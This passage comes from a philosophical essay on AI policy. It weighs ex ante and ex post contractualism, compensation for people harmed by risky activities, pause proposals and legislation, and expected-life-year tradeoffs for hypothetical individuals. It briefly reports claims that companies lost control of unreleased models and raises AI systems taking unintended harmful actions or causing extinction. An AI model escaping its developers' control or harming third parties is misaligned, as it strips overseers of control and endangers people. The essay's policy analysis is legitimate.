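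Representative Lori Trahan's revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, would also let the government block dangerous models, but it sets no binding federal safety standards. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations asked Senate leaders in a September letter for enforceable standards written by the government and mandatory independent evaluations (ARI, 2026), partly because they thought companies had not been open about losing control of unreleased models. If they are right, a standard that relies on companies' own reports could leave most of the risk in place. The young adult would then have nearly the same complaint as at full speed.

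### Paying the people who lose

Every compromise leaves somebody worse off than another policy would, and one response is to compensate them. The philosopher Yunmeng Cai holds that people may impose a risk only if they guarantee its victims enough compensation to reduce the harm to a reasonable degree. Endörfer thinks we need something like this principle for activities such as air travel, because banning them would be too great a burden. Scanlon accepts that compensation might matter in some cases but has not taken a position on it.

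Endörfer argues that ex ante contractualists can't explain why we owe victims this compensation. Suppose that a million dollars would be fair compensation for Jeb, the farmer hit by debris from a plane. His chance of the injury was one in a million, so his ex ante complaint was worth a dollar. An airline that had posted a dollar to each of the ten million people under its flight paths would have answered every complaint in full. It would owe Jeb nothing more once the debris hit him. (The dollar figures aren't Endörfer's.)

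An ex ante contractualist could reply that Jeb would much rather have insurance than a dollar, because the money matters more to him after he has lost an arm. With ten injuries expected, insurance would cost the airline the same ten million dollars. This seems to be a good argument for promising compensation, but it doesn't explain why Jeb has a claim to it if nobody promised it. Ex post contractualists can explain that more easily, since they give his complaint the full weight of a lost arm. Compensation also makes their view less restrictive than critics suppose, because Jeb's burden from the flights is smaller if the airline pays him.

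Money can't reduce the burden of someone who has died. Even if anyone could tell which families to pay, a payment to the patient's family would help them and not her. A catastrophe that killed everyone would leave no families to pay.

The SAFE AI draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This liability could compensate people harmed when an AI system disrupts a hospital, and it might make developers more careful generally. But it gives them no additional reason to avoid extinction, since they wouldn't be alive to be sued.

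The remaining option is to make offers in advance. Morgan-Knapp (2015), in *Nonconsequentialist Precaution*, argues that regulators should permit a socially useful but risky activity only if nobody can expect to be worse off because of it. They can meet this condition by requiring strict safety standards or by redirecting some of the benefits to people who would otherwise lose.

Under the strict standards in the table, the young adult faces a 5 percent risk of catastrophe. He would break even if AI added about 2.6 years to his life whenever there was no catastrophe, because 0.95 × 52.6 ≈ 50. Guaranteed access to new medicines could plausibly add that much. But a government that waited until AI was safe could give him the same medicines later, so he can count only what he gains from having them sooner, which may be very little for a healthy young man.

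The patient could ask for something in return for a ten-year pause. To make up for the 4.66 expected years she would lose, research funding would have to raise her chance of a cure by about 26 percentage points, almost as much as AI would have. Early access to unapproved drugs is cheaper, but most drugs that get through phase 1 fail in later trials. Even if a drug had a 20 percent chance of giving her all eighteen extra years, access would be worth only 3.6 expected years, minus any harm from side effects.

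She might also point out that the government could have offered her both without a pause. An offer that only a pause makes possible would be harder to dismiss. For example, the government could take the chips and researchers that had been building general AI and put them to work on her disease.

### When a pause goes wrong

A pause in one country may just move AI development to another. If less careful developers took over and the risk rose from 10 to 12 percent, the pause would shorten the young adult's life expectancy by a year. The patient would also lose a little, even if foreign companies found her cure just as quickly, so neither of them would have any reason to accept such a pause.

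Some leading developers say they would slow down if others did. According to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, a press release from Bernie Sanders's office, Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, said in January that he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies were also pausing. Dario Amodei said in February that he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down on similar terms. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research, according to Representative George Whitesides's office.

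Conditional promises are easy to make, because everyone can wait for someone else to go first. Still, they suggest that mistrust is a large part of the problem, and inspections can reduce mistrust. Sanders and Casar's bill would commit the United States to seeking international agreements and using export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere.

An agreement would become harder to enforce as chips and algorithms improved, because a system that now takes an enormous data centre to train might later need only a small one. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose proposal Bostrom discusses, would also ban research into better algorithms. That would slow the trend, but a government would have to police what scientists study and publish, and those scientists would have complaints too.

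Technical progress also makes it dangerous to end a pause suddenly. Companies with better chips and years of untested ideas could make large advances in a few months. Limits on how fast capabilities may grow, like those in the SAFE AI draft, could make the restart more gradual.

The pause might also never end. In 2011, after the Fukushima disaster, Germany shut its oldest nuclear reactors for a planned three months, and they never restarted. But biologists who halted some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 agreed the next year to resume them under safety rules.

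If a pause became permanent, the young adult could have a complaint against the policy meant to protect him. If a successful launch would give him Bostrom's 1,400 years, he gains about 120 expected years from a ten-year pause that removes a 10 percent risk, but loses more than 1,200 if the pause is permanent. The pause therefore lowers his life expectancy if it has more than about a 9 percent chance of never ending. If AI would add only twenty years to his life, the threshold is about 35 percent.

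A law could keep a pause from continuing through inertia by ending it on a fixed date unless the legislature voted to renew it. Supporters would then have to show that the danger remained. But the first vote would have to come within months to help a patient with two years to live, and by then researchers might have learned very little about whether the systems were safe.
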